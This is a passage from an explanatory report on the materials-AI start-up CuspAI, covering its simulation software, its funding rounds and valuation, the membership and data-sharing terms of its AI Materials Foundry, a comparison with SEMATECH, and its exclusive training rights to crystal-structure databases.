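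Researchers can connect UMA to a Monte Carlo simulation in kUPS themselves, and kUPS's design should make this easier than it is in older programs. Doing so could make the simulations more accurate. When Li and colleagues replaced the traditional force field in gRASPA with a machine-learned potential, its results for carbon dioxide in a MOF with exposed magnesium atoms agreed much better with experiments.

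### The connection to ALCHEMI

ALCHEMI (AI Lab for Chemistry and Materials Innovation) is Nvidia's software for simulating chemistry on its processors. Its lowest layer contains routines that most simulations need, such as listing which atoms are close together and calculating electric forces over long distances. The layer above contains tools for running many simulations at once. In March 2026 Nvidia released two services, one that finds the most stable arrangement of each structure in a batch and one that simulates how the atoms in each structure move, according to Nvidia's *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy*.

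CuspAI built kUPS with help from the ALCHEMI team. CuspAI said in its July release that kUPS "is integrating with" ALCHEMI, so the integration was unfinished when the Foundry launched. kUPS runs on JAX, a Python library for fast numerical work, while the first ALCHEMI routines were for PyTorch, a rival library. Nvidia has since added JAX support, which should let kUPS call the routines directly. CuspAI has also released Tojax, which converts PyTorch models to JAX, and has used it to publish versions of UMA and MACE for kUPS.

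A good connection would save CuspAI from writing and tuning every low-level routine itself. It would give the company little advantage over competitors, because Nvidia is also working with the developers of other simulation programs, including TorchSim, which runs thousands of structures in batches much as kUPS does.

### Choosing what to make

After the simulations, only a few candidates go on to weeks of laboratory work. CuspAI has described the selection in two ways. In December 2025, Edwards and Welling wrote that the system selected experiments for "their expected contribution to reducing uncertainty". The July release says that MIRA selects "the most promising" candidates. These aims can conflict, because an experiment that is almost certain to succeed may do little to reduce uncertainty.

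The British statistician Dennis Lindley worked out how to measure the value of an experiment in 1956. Start with several possible explanations, or models, and a probability for each. The uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each model and the sum runs over all of them. Two equally likely models give one bit of uncertainty, and a model known to be right gives zero. The expected information from an experiment is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after seeing the result, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

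Imagine two equally credible models of how MOFs bind carbon dioxide, A and B, and three candidates that a laboratory could test.

| Candidate | Chance of working if A is right | Chance of working if B is right | Overall chance | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| R | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 |

If R works, the probability that model A is right rises from 50% to 90%, and if R fails, the probability that model B is right rises by the same amount. Either result reduces the uncertainty about which model is right from 1 bit to 0.47. Q's result is just as hard to predict as R's, but it wouldn't help determine which model is right, because both models predict the same odds for it.

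A customer who wants one working material should test P. A company that expects to run hundreds more searches may do better with R, since the result would improve its predictions for every similar MOF. Researchers often compromise by scoring each candidate on its predicted performance plus a bonus for uncertainty, and reduce the bonus as a project nears its end. They can also divide the score by the time or money the experiment would take. CuspAI hasn't said how MIRA makes this trade-off, or who decides when the most useful experiment for a paying partner isn't the one that would most improve the model.

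All such methods depend on a realistic estimate of uncertainty. A common way to get one is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. But if all the networks were trained on the same DFT calculations, they may give nearly the same wrong answer, and the method will skip the experiment that would have exposed the mistake.

### Recipes, laboratories and results

CuspAI says MIRA designs synthesis routes to suit the equipment in the Foundry's laboratories. The company has published neither the method nor a success rate. The A-Lab in Berkeley also used software to choose ingredients and temperatures, and by its own corrected count only 30% of its recipes worked. At that rate, three independent recipes for the same material would all fail about a third of the time. The A-Lab was making powders from stable compounds, which is easier in some ways than crystallising a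 new MOF or growing a thin film on a chip.

MIRA then chooses a laboratory by "capability, geography and throughput", according to the release. SiliconANGLE also mentions production capacity. Matching jobs to equipment is a familiar scheduling problem and probably the least doubtful part of the cycle. Comparing results from different laboratories may be harder. Laboratories that measured how strongly carbon dioxide binds to the same well-known MOFs disagreed by about 0.015 eV, which at room temperature changes how much gas a MOF takes up from a dilute mixture by a factor of nearly two. If MIRA sent two candidates to different laboratories, a difference that size between their results might have nothing to do with the materials.

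The last step is to feed the results back so that MIRA "sharpens its predictions with every cycle". A few dozen measurements are a tiny number beside the millions of structures the models were trained on, and they are useful only if the laboratory records what went wrong. A failed crystallisation is evidence about the recipe, while a MOF that crystallises but does not take up carbon dioxide is evidence about the simulation. According to the release, "every validated experimental result" will be added to the Foundry's data. If that means only successes, the data would leave out much of the information most useful for improving MIRA.

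Edwards and Welling wrote in December that the system had already achieved speed-ups of "several orders of magnitude", but didn't say which task had become faster. CuspAI could show that the cycle improves with use by recording MIRA's predictions before each round of experiments and publishing how the errors change between rounds, but it has not done so.

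## September 2025 to July 2026: how the $450 million round came together

By the summer of 2026, CuspAI had announced about $130 million in funding from two equity rounds. On 20 July it announced another $450 million. Because the share price had risen so much, investors in this round probably received a slightly smaller stake than the previous round's investors received for $100 million.

### The first $130 million

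Kahn reported that Hoxton Ventures, a London firm, led the $30 million seed round in June 2024, and that Basis Set Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners also invested significant sums. Edwards later said it was the largest seed round at the time for a start-up applying AI to materials.

The Series A followed on 10 September 2025, when CuspAI had about 30 employees. The American venture firm New Enterprise Associates (NEA) and Singapore's state-owned investor Temasek led the round, and Hyundai Motor Group and the venture arms of Nvidia and Samsung also took part. Business Weekly gave the sum as "$100 million+" and listed several individual investors, including Diederik Kingma, who had introduced the variational autoencoder with Welling. Kahn (2025), in *AI for chemistry startup CuspAI raises $100 million*, reported a valuation of $520 million, citing one source familiar with the deal. CuspAI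 declined to comment on the valuation, but Bloomberg repeated it in July 2026, according to Quartz.

By April 2026 CuspAI was in talks to raise at least $200 million at a valuation above $1 billion but had signed no terms, according to a Bloomberg report cited in a blog post from the conference Human x AI Europe. By mid-June both figures had at least roughly doubled. In between, CuspAI had released kUPS and Kemira had announced its 20 PFAS candidates, but neither obviously explains the increase. New undisclosed contracts or competition among investors may explain more of it.

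| Date | Stage | Sum | Valuation | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Seed round | $30 million | not announced | Hoxton Ventures |
| September 2025 | Series A | over $100 million | $520 million, from one source | NEA and Temasek |
| April 2026 | Reported talks | at least $200 million | over $1 billion | no terms signed |
| 17 June 2026 | Reported talks | about $400 million | $2.6 billion | Bezos Expeditions, in some accounts |
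| 20 July 2026 | Series B, confirmed | $450 million | $2.6 billion | Kleiner Perkins and NEA |

### Bezos did not lead the confirmed round

The June figures came from the *Financial Times*, but outlets relaying its report described the investors' roles differently. TNW wrote that Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's personal investment firm, was leading the round alongside Kleiner Perkins. *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round* (Deutscher, 2026) named the two only as participants. Investors had signed term sheets, which set out the main conditions, but the deal had not closed.

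In July, Kleiner Perkins and NEA led the round, and Bezos Expeditions was a significant participant. Early reports may have overstated Bezos's part, or the arrangement may have changed as the round grew by $50 million. Headlines still put Bezos first, as in Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* (2026). None of the announcements gives the amount Bezos invested. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms but doesn't have to contribute the most money, so Bezos may have invested more than either leader or much less.

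Bezos has a bigger commitment to another AI company, a new start-up that he was helping to run when Goldman (2025) reported on it in *Jeff Bezos is putting $6.2 billion—and himself as co-CEO*. TNW saw the CuspAI investment as part of a wider bet on AI for the physical world.

### Who invested, and who is also a customer

Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised the two lead investors, listed the round's investors in *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI’s US$450 Million Series B* (2026). Besides Kleiner Perkins and Bezos Expeditions, the new investors were Glade Brook Capital Partners, Lux Capital, AMD Ventures, Tru Arrow Partners, StepStone, the UK government's Sovereign AI fund and Invest-NL, the Dutch state's investment company. UKTN's *CuspAI raises £334m and launches AI Materials Foundry* adds the venture capitalist John Doerr, who led Kleiner Perkins's investment in Amazon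 in 1996 and then sat on Amazon's board. The returning investors were NEA, Temasek, Basis Set Ventures, Giant Ventures, Touring Capital, Prosus, Phoenix Court and Northzone.

Nvidia, Samsung and Hyundai became shareholders in the Series A. They are not on the law firm's list for the $450 million round, so the evidence so far does not support counting them among its backers.

| Company | Round it joined | Other connection |
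|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Series A | Foundry member, supplier of computing |
| Samsung | Series A | Foundry member |
| Hyundai | Series A | Foundry member, customer |
| AMD | Series B | potential supplier of chips; one of its directors advises CuspAI |

The AMD director is Abhi Talwalkar, who also chairs Lam Research, a Foundry member. Scott reported that Talwalkar had joined CuspAI's board, but CuspAI lists him on its advisory board, whose members normally have no vote. The launch coverage does not name AMD itself as a Foundry member.

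A customer's investment can be good evidence that a product is useful. Hyundai's engineers can judge a battery material better than a venture firm can, and a shareholder has a reason to stay patient through years of testing. Edwards thanked the company's customers for their "strategic backing" when CuspAI announced its Series A. As the company turns towards chips, having Samsung and Nvidia as shareholders may also give it access that a sales team couldn't get.

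But the overlap also makes support for CuspAI look broader than it is. Hyundai, for example, can be counted three times, as an investor, a customer and a Foundry member. A customer that owns shares can also profit from its own orders. If a company owned 2% of a start-up that investors valued at 100 times its annual revenue, signing a contract worth $1 million a year would add $100 million to the start-up's valuation and $2 million to the company's stake. That gain would be twice the first year's payment, whether or not the research found anything. There is no evidence that any of CuspAI's shareholders did this, but an order from a company with no stake would be better evidence of demand.

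Samsung's shareholding might also make its competitors wary of sharing their secrets, though Kioxia, a rival in memory chips, still joined the Foundry. Nvidia and AMD compete with each other, so having both as shareholders may reassure customers that neither controls CuspAI.

### What share of the company $450 million bought

The answer depends on whether the $2.6 billion includes the new money:

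share sold = new money ÷ (value before the round + new money)

If the $2.6 billion valuation includes the $450 million raised, the company was worth $2.15 billion before the round, and the investors bought about 17% of it. If the valuation excludes that money, the company was worth $3.05 billion after the round, and the investors bought about 15%.

The announcements don't say whether the $2.6 billion valuation includes the new money, but it probably does, so 17% is the better estimate of the share sold. New Market Pitch's *Is CuspAI really worth $2.6B?* (2026) says that the valuation the *Financial Times* reported in June included the new money, then about $400 million, as valuations in the press usually do. The round later grew by about $50 million while the reported valuation stayed at $2.6 billion. Rounding could hide an increase of that size, which would barely change the share anyway.

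CuspAI's valuation rose fivefold in ten months, from $520 million to $2.6 billion, but part of the increase is the $450 million in cash. Sacra says the $520 million also included the money from the Series A round. On that basis, the Series A investors bought about 19% of the company, and its value then grew 4.1-fold, from $520 million to $2.15 billion, before the new cash. Leaving aside any other new shares, a $10 million investment in September 2025 would have been worth about $41 million on paper in July.

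Even the $2.15 billion may overstate CuspAI's value. Investors calculate a valuation by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, but the newest shares often carry extra rights, such as the right to recover their owners' investment first if the company is sold. If CuspAI were later sold for $1 billion, a plain 17.3% share would bring the new investors $173 million, while the right to be repaid first would bring them $450 million and leave less for the founders and staff. CuspAI has not published the terms of its shares.

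Kleiner Perkins's part in setting the price is more informative than NEA's because Kleiner Perkins had no announced earlier stake. NEA already owned shares, so a higher price raised the paper value of its existing stake, although it also had to pay that price for the new shares.

### At least $70 million more

The three announced rounds add up to about $580 million. CuspAI says on its website that it has raised over $650 million, and Tech.eu puts the total above $670 million, but neither explains the difference.

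The Series A was for "$100 million+", but it would have had to reach $170 million to explain the gap by itself. The company may instead have sold shares privately between September 2025 and July 2026. Human x AI Europe wrote that new contracts had lifted the valuation to about $800 million before the spring talks. It gave no source, and contracts alone don't set a private company's valuation, which usually comes from the price someone offers for its shares. A sale of $70 million of shares at an $800 million valuation would explain both the gap and the reported valuation, but this is a guess. It would also reduce the Series A investors' gain from 4.1 times to about 3.8 times, because the extra shares would have diluted theirs.

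British companies must file a notice of each share issue, including the amount paid, so readers can check the round against CuspAI's filings at Companies House.

### Laboratories and a California office

Edwards told Axios (2026) that turning a virtual design into a physical product was CuspAI's hardest challenge. Much of the money is for that problem. Scott reported that the funding would help pay for laboratories in Cambridge, Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area, through some arrangement with Foundry partners. A Chinese summary from 中财网, *贝索斯4.5亿美元押注AI芯片新材料公司* (2026), links the laboratories to shortages of experimental data, testing and computing power.

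This is a change of direction, because in 2025 CuspAI planned to leave testing to its commercial partners. Sacra described it then as not owning or running chemistry laboratories, which kept its costs down. More control over a laboratory would let CuspAI test candidates without waiting for a customer's chemists and record failures that a customer might have no reason to share. It's not clear how much control it will have, because "with Foundry partners" could mean anything from a jointly owned building to rented bench space.

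John Giannandrea, who formerly ran AI work at Google and Apple, is working part-time to help set up the California operation. TNW reported that CuspAI is also opening an office in Singapore and hiring in Cambridge, Amsterdam, Berlin, Tokyo and the United States. Coulter (2026), in *CuspAI lands $450m round to accelerate AI materials discovery*, also describes expansion across the US, Europe and Asia. Sovereign AI (2026) says the funding will also be used to develop the AI platform and bring it into industrial use.

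CuspAI has not published a budget. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, $450 million would pay 300 people for five years, ten times as many as the company employed in September 2025. That would leave nothing for laboratories or computing, so CuspAI either plans to spend heavily on those or wants a large reserve.

### Contracts without revenue figures

CuspAI has not disclosed its revenue. Deutscher, citing the *Financial Times*, named ASML, Meta and Hyundai as early customers, but that does not show what each one pays. Meta's known work with CuspAI, for example, produced an open dataset, and a company can do that kind of research with a partner without buying anything.

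Sacra says customers pay for access to the platform and for custom searches, and that CuspAI's scientists work closely with them. Any royalties would come later. Kahn reported that CuspAI was also designing materials for its own projects, but had so far concentrated on orders from partners with what Edwards called "clear problems and a clear route to market".

The only published measure of CuspAI's sales growth is its statement in December 2025 that the value of its contracts had grown twentyfold in 21 months. The starting figure was probably very small, because the founders incorporated the company in March 2024, at the beginning of that period. The increase could have been from $100,000 to $2 million or from $1 million to $20 million. CuspAI said its team had also grown twentyfold over the same period. If it started with the two founders, it had 40 people by December, which is consistent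 with the 30 or so employees it had in September.

Contract value also differs from revenue. A three-year contract for $6 million adds the full $6 million to contract value when the customer signs, but only about $2 million a year to revenue. If some payments depend on finding a successful material, the company may never receive them.

New Market Pitch found two outside estimates of CuspAI's annual revenue, $3.8 million and $7.5 million, and rightly treated them as rough indications. At those figures, the $2.6 billion valuation would be 684 or 347 times revenue, or 566 or 287 times excluding the new cash. The stock market valued Schrödinger, an established maker of chemistry software, at about 4 times revenue, and Recursion, which uses AI to look for drugs, at about 25 times. PhysicsX, a private company that applies AI to engineering, was valued at about 48 times its expected 2026 revenue.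 Even if CuspAI's revenue were five times either estimate, its multiple would still be higher than any of these.

### Why investors paid it

CuspAI's investors hoped its income would grow much larger. Coyne, whose firm co-led the round, compared CuspAI's work on atoms with what language models had done for information, and argued that the founders' track records made success more likely. Lila Tretikov, who led NEA's first investment, told Kahn that CuspAI had strong staff, good data and models further along than its competitors'.

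NEA also cited a test of MOFGEN, CuspAI's model for generating MOFs. According to Human x AI Europe, 49% of MOFGEN's structures were valid, unique and novel, compared with 10% for Microsoft's models and 16% for Meta's. The test checks only whether a structure makes chemical sense and differs from the other generated structures and from known ones. A MOF can pass it and still be impossible to make or useless at trapping a gas.

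Some other claims went further than the results. Edwards told Kahn in September 2025 that CuspAI had shown it could produce a completely new material to a customer's request within six months, and might cut that to one or two months within two years. CuspAI has not identified this material. If Edwards meant the carbon-capture project, its materials may have met a specification, but none outperformed products already on sale. Doerr told Tech.eu in July that the platform was "already solving hard problems across industries", and gave removing PFAS from drinking water and designing chip materials as examples. At the time, the public record contained 20 untested candidate materials for PFAS removal and no chip material.

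New Market Pitch, which sells market research, called the price "aggressive but plausible, not fully justified". It thought the Kemira project was the best evidence for CuspAI, and that the company's most valuable asset would eventually be laboratory results that competitors could not copy. Sacra was more concerned about costs. If every search needs its own team of scientists, CuspAI will have to hire each time it signs a customer, and its profit margins will be closer to a consultancy's than a software company's. Free models from larger companies could also reduce what customers will pay for predictions.

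As a rough calculation, if CuspAI earned a 3% royalty on sales of its materials and investors valued it at 20 times its yearly royalties, it would need $130 million a year in royalties to be worth $2.6 billion. Those materials would need sales of $4.3 billion a year. If the chance of success were only one in ten, success would have to mean sales of $43 billion a year to justify the same valuation. Chipmakers worldwide spend roughly $70 billion a year on all materials. CuspAI would also earn fees and could sell into other industries, so it would not need to dominate the chip-materials market. However, the calculation leaves out its costs and the years of testing before the first royalty.

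## 20 July 2026: who joined the Foundry and how it is meant to work

CuspAI can design materials on its own computers, but it mostly relies on other organisations to make and use them. It tried to recruit those organisations in advance through the Foundry. The launch release, printed by North American Clean Energy, listed 31 industrial and technology partners, 15 laboratories and 3 data partners. CuspAI's software agent, MIRA, is meant to coordinate their work.

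That makes 49 names, though published totals differ. CuspAI wrote "over 45", and The Star reported "more than 48". A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, said it was joining 47 other partners, which makes 48. One member may have signed up after A*STAR finished its text. Two of the 49 names partly overlap, because the University of Cambridge is a founding partner of the Henry Royce Institute, Britain's national institute for materials research. The number could grow, since the Foundry's web page has a form for others who want to join.

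### What the members bring

| Main business | Partners | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AMD, Kioxia, Nvidia, Samsung, VisionPower | 5 |
| Chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, ASMPT, Hitachi High-Tech, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | 5 |
| Materials for chips and displays | Fujifilm, JSR, Merck, Qnity, Resonac, Universal Display | 6 |
| Other chemicals, catalysts and industrial materials | 3M, Henkel, Johnson Matthey, Kemira, Mitsui Chemicals, Topsoe, Umicore | 7 |
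| Solar cells | Caelux, Oxford PV | 2 |
| Cars and tyres | Goodyear, Hyundai | 2 |
| Software, telecoms and online services | LG CNS, Meta, SoftBank | 3 |
| Scientific instruments | Shimadzu | 1 |

Several of these companies would fit in more than one row. The Merck on the list is probably the German company, which sells chemicals to chipmakers, not the American drug maker.

Just over half of the 31 members make chips or displays or supply companies that do, which fits CuspAI's shift towards chips. Nine are Japanese. The list does not include ASML, reportedly an early customer, or TSMC and Intel, Samsung's main rivals in making the most advanced processors. It does include AMD, which most news reports did not mention. Like Hyundai, Nvidia and Samsung, AMD is both a member and a shareholder.

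The industrial companies joined the Foundry mainly because they know what they need. Welling said in Latent Space's *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, a podcast interview from February 2026, that CuspAI started work in a new direction only once it found a good industrial partner. Welling thought getting a material into use was so complex that it required people who knew the field.

Nvidia will provide computing infrastructure, though CuspAI did not specify in its release whether Nvidia is donating, discounting or selling it. Meta is contributing UMA, which anyone can already download, so its membership helps the others only if its researchers also do some of the work, as they did on carbon capture. The publisher Wiley and the owners of the two main crystal databases are the data partners and supply their records under licence.

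The 15 laboratories are to do the synthesis and testing. Seven are Dutch, and only A*STAR is outside Europe. Four are companies, including the Danish firm ATLANT 3D, which deposits very thin films in small spots, and the German firm hte, which runs many catalyst tests in parallel. The rest are universities and research institutes.

At the University of Cambridge, Shijing Sun's group is building robotic equipment that makes samples, measures them and tests how they perform. Sun has separate funding for a project with Aron Walsh, CuspAI's chief scientific officer, to feed laboratory results back into generative models. Researchers have evaluated most of these models only in simulations. Two of the Dutch institutes, AMOLF and DIFFER, had already started similar work. In May 2025 they launched HELIOS, an AI-guided facility for discovering solar materials, with the computing institute CWI, according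 to AMOLF's *Lab Stories*.

The network is meant to have regional hubs in the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to IO+'s *45 companies are collaborating on an AI network for new materials* (2026). It launched without an American laboratory, which may be one reason CuspAI wants to support one in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Signed agreements and good wishes

A few members have made definite commitments to CuspAI, some before the Foundry existed. Hyundai Motor Group (2025) announced on 6 November that it had signed a partnership agreement that set up a framework for joint work. Kemira also has a framework agreement, and Water Online reported that in May 2026 Kemira and CuspAI were planning further programmes on other classes of material. A*STAR has committed to five years.

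Most of the other public support consists of friendly statements. In August 2026 CuspAI had 22 of them on its website, and none included a sum of money, a number of staff or a deadline. Imec was among the more specific, offering its experimental equipment and knowledge of computing. Resonac, a Japanese maker of chip materials, looked forward to "exploring how emerging AI capabilities can help". Fifteen of the 31 industrial and technology partners, including Samsung and AMD, had no statement there.

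One benefit of membership, according to CuspAI's release, is that members "will get to learn about" the latest methods, including how to run MIRA inside their own research departments. That sounds more like a training programme than a search for a material. The Henry Royce Institute (2026) likewise expects to help build a "community of practice" by contributing expertise, facilities and networks. Mitsui Chemicals hopes to absorb the technology and become more competitive. A company could value these benefits without asking CuspAI to find a material, so the number of members is weak evidence of demand for CuspAI's searches. Some founding members may be paying for projects that last years, while others may have agreed only to attend some workshops.

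### An imagined request

SiliconANGLE gives the example of a chipmaker that asks MIRA for a material for a chip's wiring. The details below are invented, but the steps follow the order CuspAI describes.

1. The chipmaker wants a metal or compound for wires 12 nanometres wide. It must contain no ruthenium or iridium, conduct about as well as ruthenium at that width, and form at below 400 °C. The company enters these conditions in its private copy of the system, along with ten years of its own results on materials it has rejected.
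2. MIRA generates 200,000 candidates. A machine-learned potential removes all but 2,000 as too unstable, and DFT calculations estimate how well those would conduct in a narrow wire. Twelve look promising.
3. Chemists at CuspAI and the chipmaker read the list and strike out five, because no suitable vapour exists to carry one of the elements onto a wafer.
4. MIRA plans how to deposit the other seven and looks for a laboratory. ATLANT 3D could put small patches of all seven on one wafer, so it gets the first round. Imec, which can process wafers much as a factory does, would test any that survived.
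5. Four of the seven never form the intended compound. Two form but conduct half as well as predicted. One meets the target, and the measurements go back to the chipmaker's private copy.

At this point the chipmaker has one good film on a flat surface. It still has to make wires from the material and qualify them for production.

The third step matters because people still do much of the choosing. Welling told Latent Space that a chemist would still decide which materials on a list were good, and that he did not expect a laboratory to run without people "for a long time". In February, some of the agents meant to direct the calculations and experiments were more mature than others. CuspAI has not published an example of MIRA taking a request through every step.

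In the fourth step the secret leaves the private copy, because a laboratory has to know what it is making. Software can't prevent this, so the chipmaker would rely on its contract with the laboratory. Some of the laboratories have close ties to the chipmaker's competitors or suppliers. A*STAR has run a chip-packaging centre with Applied Materials since 2011, and a US$188 million investment in 2016 paid for the centre's expansion. If MIRA proposed sending one of Lam Research's candidate materials to Singapore, Lam would want to know which A*STAR institute would handle it. CuspAI's main partner there is the Institute of Materials Research and Engineering, while Applied Materials set up its centre with the Institute of Microelectronics.

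### Singapore, and three-way projects

The A*STAR partnership is the only Foundry project that CuspAI said was under way at the launch. CuspAI will design materials, and A*STAR's materials institute will make and test them. They will begin with semiconductors, carbon capture and advanced electronics, and later add alloys and ceramics for extreme conditions and materials that control sound or light. The first search had started by 20 July, but A*STAR did not name the target, the company that wants it or the budget. The Singaporean state has an interest in both partners, because it owns Temasek, which co-led CuspAI's Series A.

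The institute has what A*STAR calls Southeast Asia's first fully autonomous laboratory for MOFs, the materials that most of CuspAI's published work is about. A robot is useful there because MOF recipes often fail, and it can try more of them than a chemist can. If each recipe for a certain MOF had an independent 10% chance of producing crystals, a chemist who tried 10 recipes would have a 65% chance of making the MOF, while a robot that tried 30 would have a 96% chance. Trying more recipes won't help if the predicted structure can't exist.

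Edwards said designs for industrial partners could now enter synthesis and testing "within months, not years", but that is only the time needed to start laboratory work. The MOF equipment would also be of little use for the chip projects, which need thin films on wafers.

Nvidia, too, would most likely work on new materials in "three-way collaborations" with CuspAI and one other partner, Nvidia's Geetika Gupta told Bloomberg, according to The Star. This would make the Foundry a collection of separate projects with CuspAI at the centre of each. It is also much easier to organise, since it involves 31 relationships rather than the 465 pairs of companies that would have to be satisfied if all 31 industrial and technology partners shared information directly.

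### Shared learning and private data

CuspAI promises members that the system will improve for everyone and that their data will stay private, which are hard to combine. Its release describes a "compounding intelligence loop", in which breakthroughs inside the network could speed up discovery far beyond it, and adds that "every validated experimental result returned through Foundry programmes" will extend CuspAI's lead in data. The release also says, "Partner data is protected in private Foundry instances," meaning separate copies of the system for separate partners. TNW wrote that members would pool their data, but the release does not promise that, and companies with valuable secrets would be unlikely to agree to it.

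Both promises could hold if CuspAI trained a shared model without collecting the members' data. In federated learning, the standard way to do this, each member trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the model's new weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The organiser averages them:

shared weights = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here w₁ is the set of weights from the first member and n₁ is the number of measurements that member used. If one company has 40 measurements and another has 60, the first company's weights count for 40% of the average and the second's for 60%. Every member then receives the averaged model, and the process repeats.

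This works best with many participants. If there are only two, and each knows how many measurements the other used, either can subtract its own weights from the total and recover the other's exactly. It can then run both versions of the model on a list of compounds and see which compounds the other company's experiments made more attractive. Adding random noise to the weights makes this harder, but with only a few dozen measurements the noise may obscure what the model has learned.

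Even if the weights stayed completely secret, sharing a model would still pose a commercial problem. Suppose Lam Research discovers through the Foundry that a family of molybdenum compounds conducts unexpectedly well in narrow wires. If the shared model learns this, Tokyo Electron's next search will rank those compounds near the top, and Tokyo Electron will benefit from Lam's experiments without seeing the data. If the model doesn't learn it, Tokyo Electron's search will be no better than before. The companies that could make most use of a result are often the owner's direct competitors. A water-treatment company could use the same result without threatening Lam's business, but it would learn very little from it.

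Members could instead choose which results to share. A company might release its measurements after filing a patent, since the patent office will normally publish the application 18 months later anyway. It might also release failures from abandoned projects, which would help fill the gap left by databases that contain only successes. But failures can be sensitive too, because disclosing them saves competitors from repeating them.

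The least risky option is to share only general lessons. Welling gave Latent Space an example from before the Foundry. If CuspAI's chemists found that a porous material collapses when shaken, the company would add a stability test to its tools. Every later customer would benefit from the test without learning which material collapsed. But Welling also said that even if CuspAI fully automated one problem, it would more or less have to start again on the next, with different equipment and retrained models. If so, members would learn something from each other's projects, but the gains would probably accumulate more slowly than "compounding" suggests.

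CuspAI may also mean different things by "partner data" and "results". A private copy could protect everything a company brings to the Foundry, while new measurements made during a project go into CuspAI's own collection. This reading fits the wording of both promises, but members would like it least because the newest measurements are often the most valuable.

The launch documents do not specify which of these arrangements applies. Rival companies would most readily accept sharing general lessons by default and results only when a member agrees, but this would give CuspAI much less new data than "every validated experimental result" would.

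### Terms the launch documents leave out

CuspAI's release doesn't specify a membership fee or a minimum commitment of money, staff or laboratory time. Nor does it state whether a laboratory must accept the work MIRA sends, or who pays for it. A university group with one busy X-ray machine may have to choose between testing a Foundry sample and testing a doctoral student's.

Ownership could be harder to settle. In the wiring example, the chipmaker wrote the specification, CuspAI used its software to propose the compound, and a laboratory worked out how to deposit it. Each could argue for a share of the patent, and the release does not explain how to divide it. In 2025 CuspAI planned to keep part of the rights in its materials and collect royalties, but the launch documents do not say whether that plan applies to the Foundry. Universities also usually want to publish their results, while an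 industrial partner may want them kept secret for years.

The missing rules matter most for Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which compete to sell chipmakers the machines that deposit and etch thin films. Two of them could ask for nearly the same material in the same month. CuspAI could give the first to ask exclusive rights, but would then have to turn the other away. Or it could run separate searches for both, but these might lead to the same compound, and CuspAI's staff would know before either customer did. Lam's chairman, Abhi Talwalkar, is on CuspAI's advisory board, which gives the other two a reason to ask for written safeguards. Tokyo Electron said in a statement, without explaining how, that the Foundry "could disrupt the current business model in the industry".

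Some of these terms may be in private contracts, and Hyundai, Kemira and A*STAR must have agreed on at least a few of them. Outsiders can't tell whether the other members have signed anything similar.

### SEMATECH, where rivals had tried this before

American chipmakers faced the same questions in 1987, when 14 of them founded a research consortium called SEMATECH because they were falling behind Japan. They built a shared factory for experiments in Austin, Texas. AMD is the only one of the 14 that has joined the Foundry.

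| | SEMATECH in its early years | The Foundry at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $200 million a year, half from the US government | Not stated |
| Members' payments | 1% of chip sales, from $1 million to $15 million a year | Not stated |
| Members' staff | About 200 engineers on loan at a time | Not stated |
| Ownership of results | SEMATECH owned them and licensed them to members | Not stated |
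| Control | The member companies | CuspAI runs the central platform |

SEMATECH's annual budget would be roughly $500 million at today's prices, more than CuspAI's whole $450 million round. This gives an idea of what serious shared work on chip manufacturing has cost, though the comparison is a little unfair because SEMATECH had to equip a factory, while CuspAI can use existing laboratories.

The founders first planned to develop manufacturing processes together. They soon found that their companies did not want to reveal their best methods, so SEMATECH turned to a problem they had in common, the poor quality of American chipmaking equipment. It paid toolmakers to improve their machines and tested the results, which every member could then buy. Some members disliked the change. Micron and LSI Logic left in 1992, and Harris followed. (Talwalkar later ran LSI.)

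American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales in the early 1990s. It is still uncertain how much of that was due to SEMATECH, because Intel's processors were selling very well, South Korean companies were taking memory sales from Japan, and a trade agreement had changed the market. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that membership led the companies to cut their own research spending by about $300 million in total. They took this as a sign that the members had stopped paying separately for the same work.

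If the Foundry's members behave the same way, they will share most readily where none of them would lose an advantage. They could agree on how laboratories should measure a thin film, for example, or pay for better simulations of metals in narrow trenches. They would keep new compounds in separate contracts. Imec has long divided its work this way. Companies pay to join its shared programmes and receive rights to use the results, and they sign individual contracts for work they want to keep to themselves.

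SEMATECH could also treat the toolmakers as suppliers to all its members. In the Foundry, the toolmakers are members and compete with one another, so members' interests conflict even over better equipment.

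## July 2026: exclusive rights to train AI on crystal databases

Two of the Foundry's three data partners run the main collections of known crystal structures. CuspAI said in the release carried by North American Clean Energy that it had secured "exclusive AI training rights" to both. Taken literally, this means no competitor can now train a model on either collection. Nobody has published the contracts, but the owners' statements and standard licences give some idea of what "exclusive" can cover.

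### What the databases hold

The Cambridge Structural Database (CSD) contains structures of organic and metal-organic crystals, including many drugs and MOFs. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), a British charity, has run it since 1965. The CSD passed 1.4 million structures in early 2026, according to CCDC's *1.4 Million Crystal Structures and Beyond*. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), run by the non-profit German institute FIZ Karlsruhe, contains structures of inorganic crystals, such as metals, oxides and minerals, published since 1913. It had 335,032 structures in April 2026, according to the institute's *ICSD News*.

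More than 35,000 of those, about a tenth, are theoretical structures from published papers rather than measurements, according to FIZ Karlsruhe's *A reason to celebrate* (2026). CuspAI nonetheless counts the ICSD among the "foundational experimental records of materials science".

### From a crystal to an entry

To measure a structure, a crystallographer typically picks out a crystal about a tenth of a millimetre across, cools it and turns it in a beam of X-rays. A detector records thousands of spots where the beam scatters strongly. Their angles follow Bragg's law,

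λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the X-rays' wavelength, d is the spacing between layers of atoms, and θ is half the angle by which the beam bends. With a common wavelength of 0.071 nm, layers 0.5 nm apart bend the beam by about 8 degrees. From many such angles, software works out the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit.

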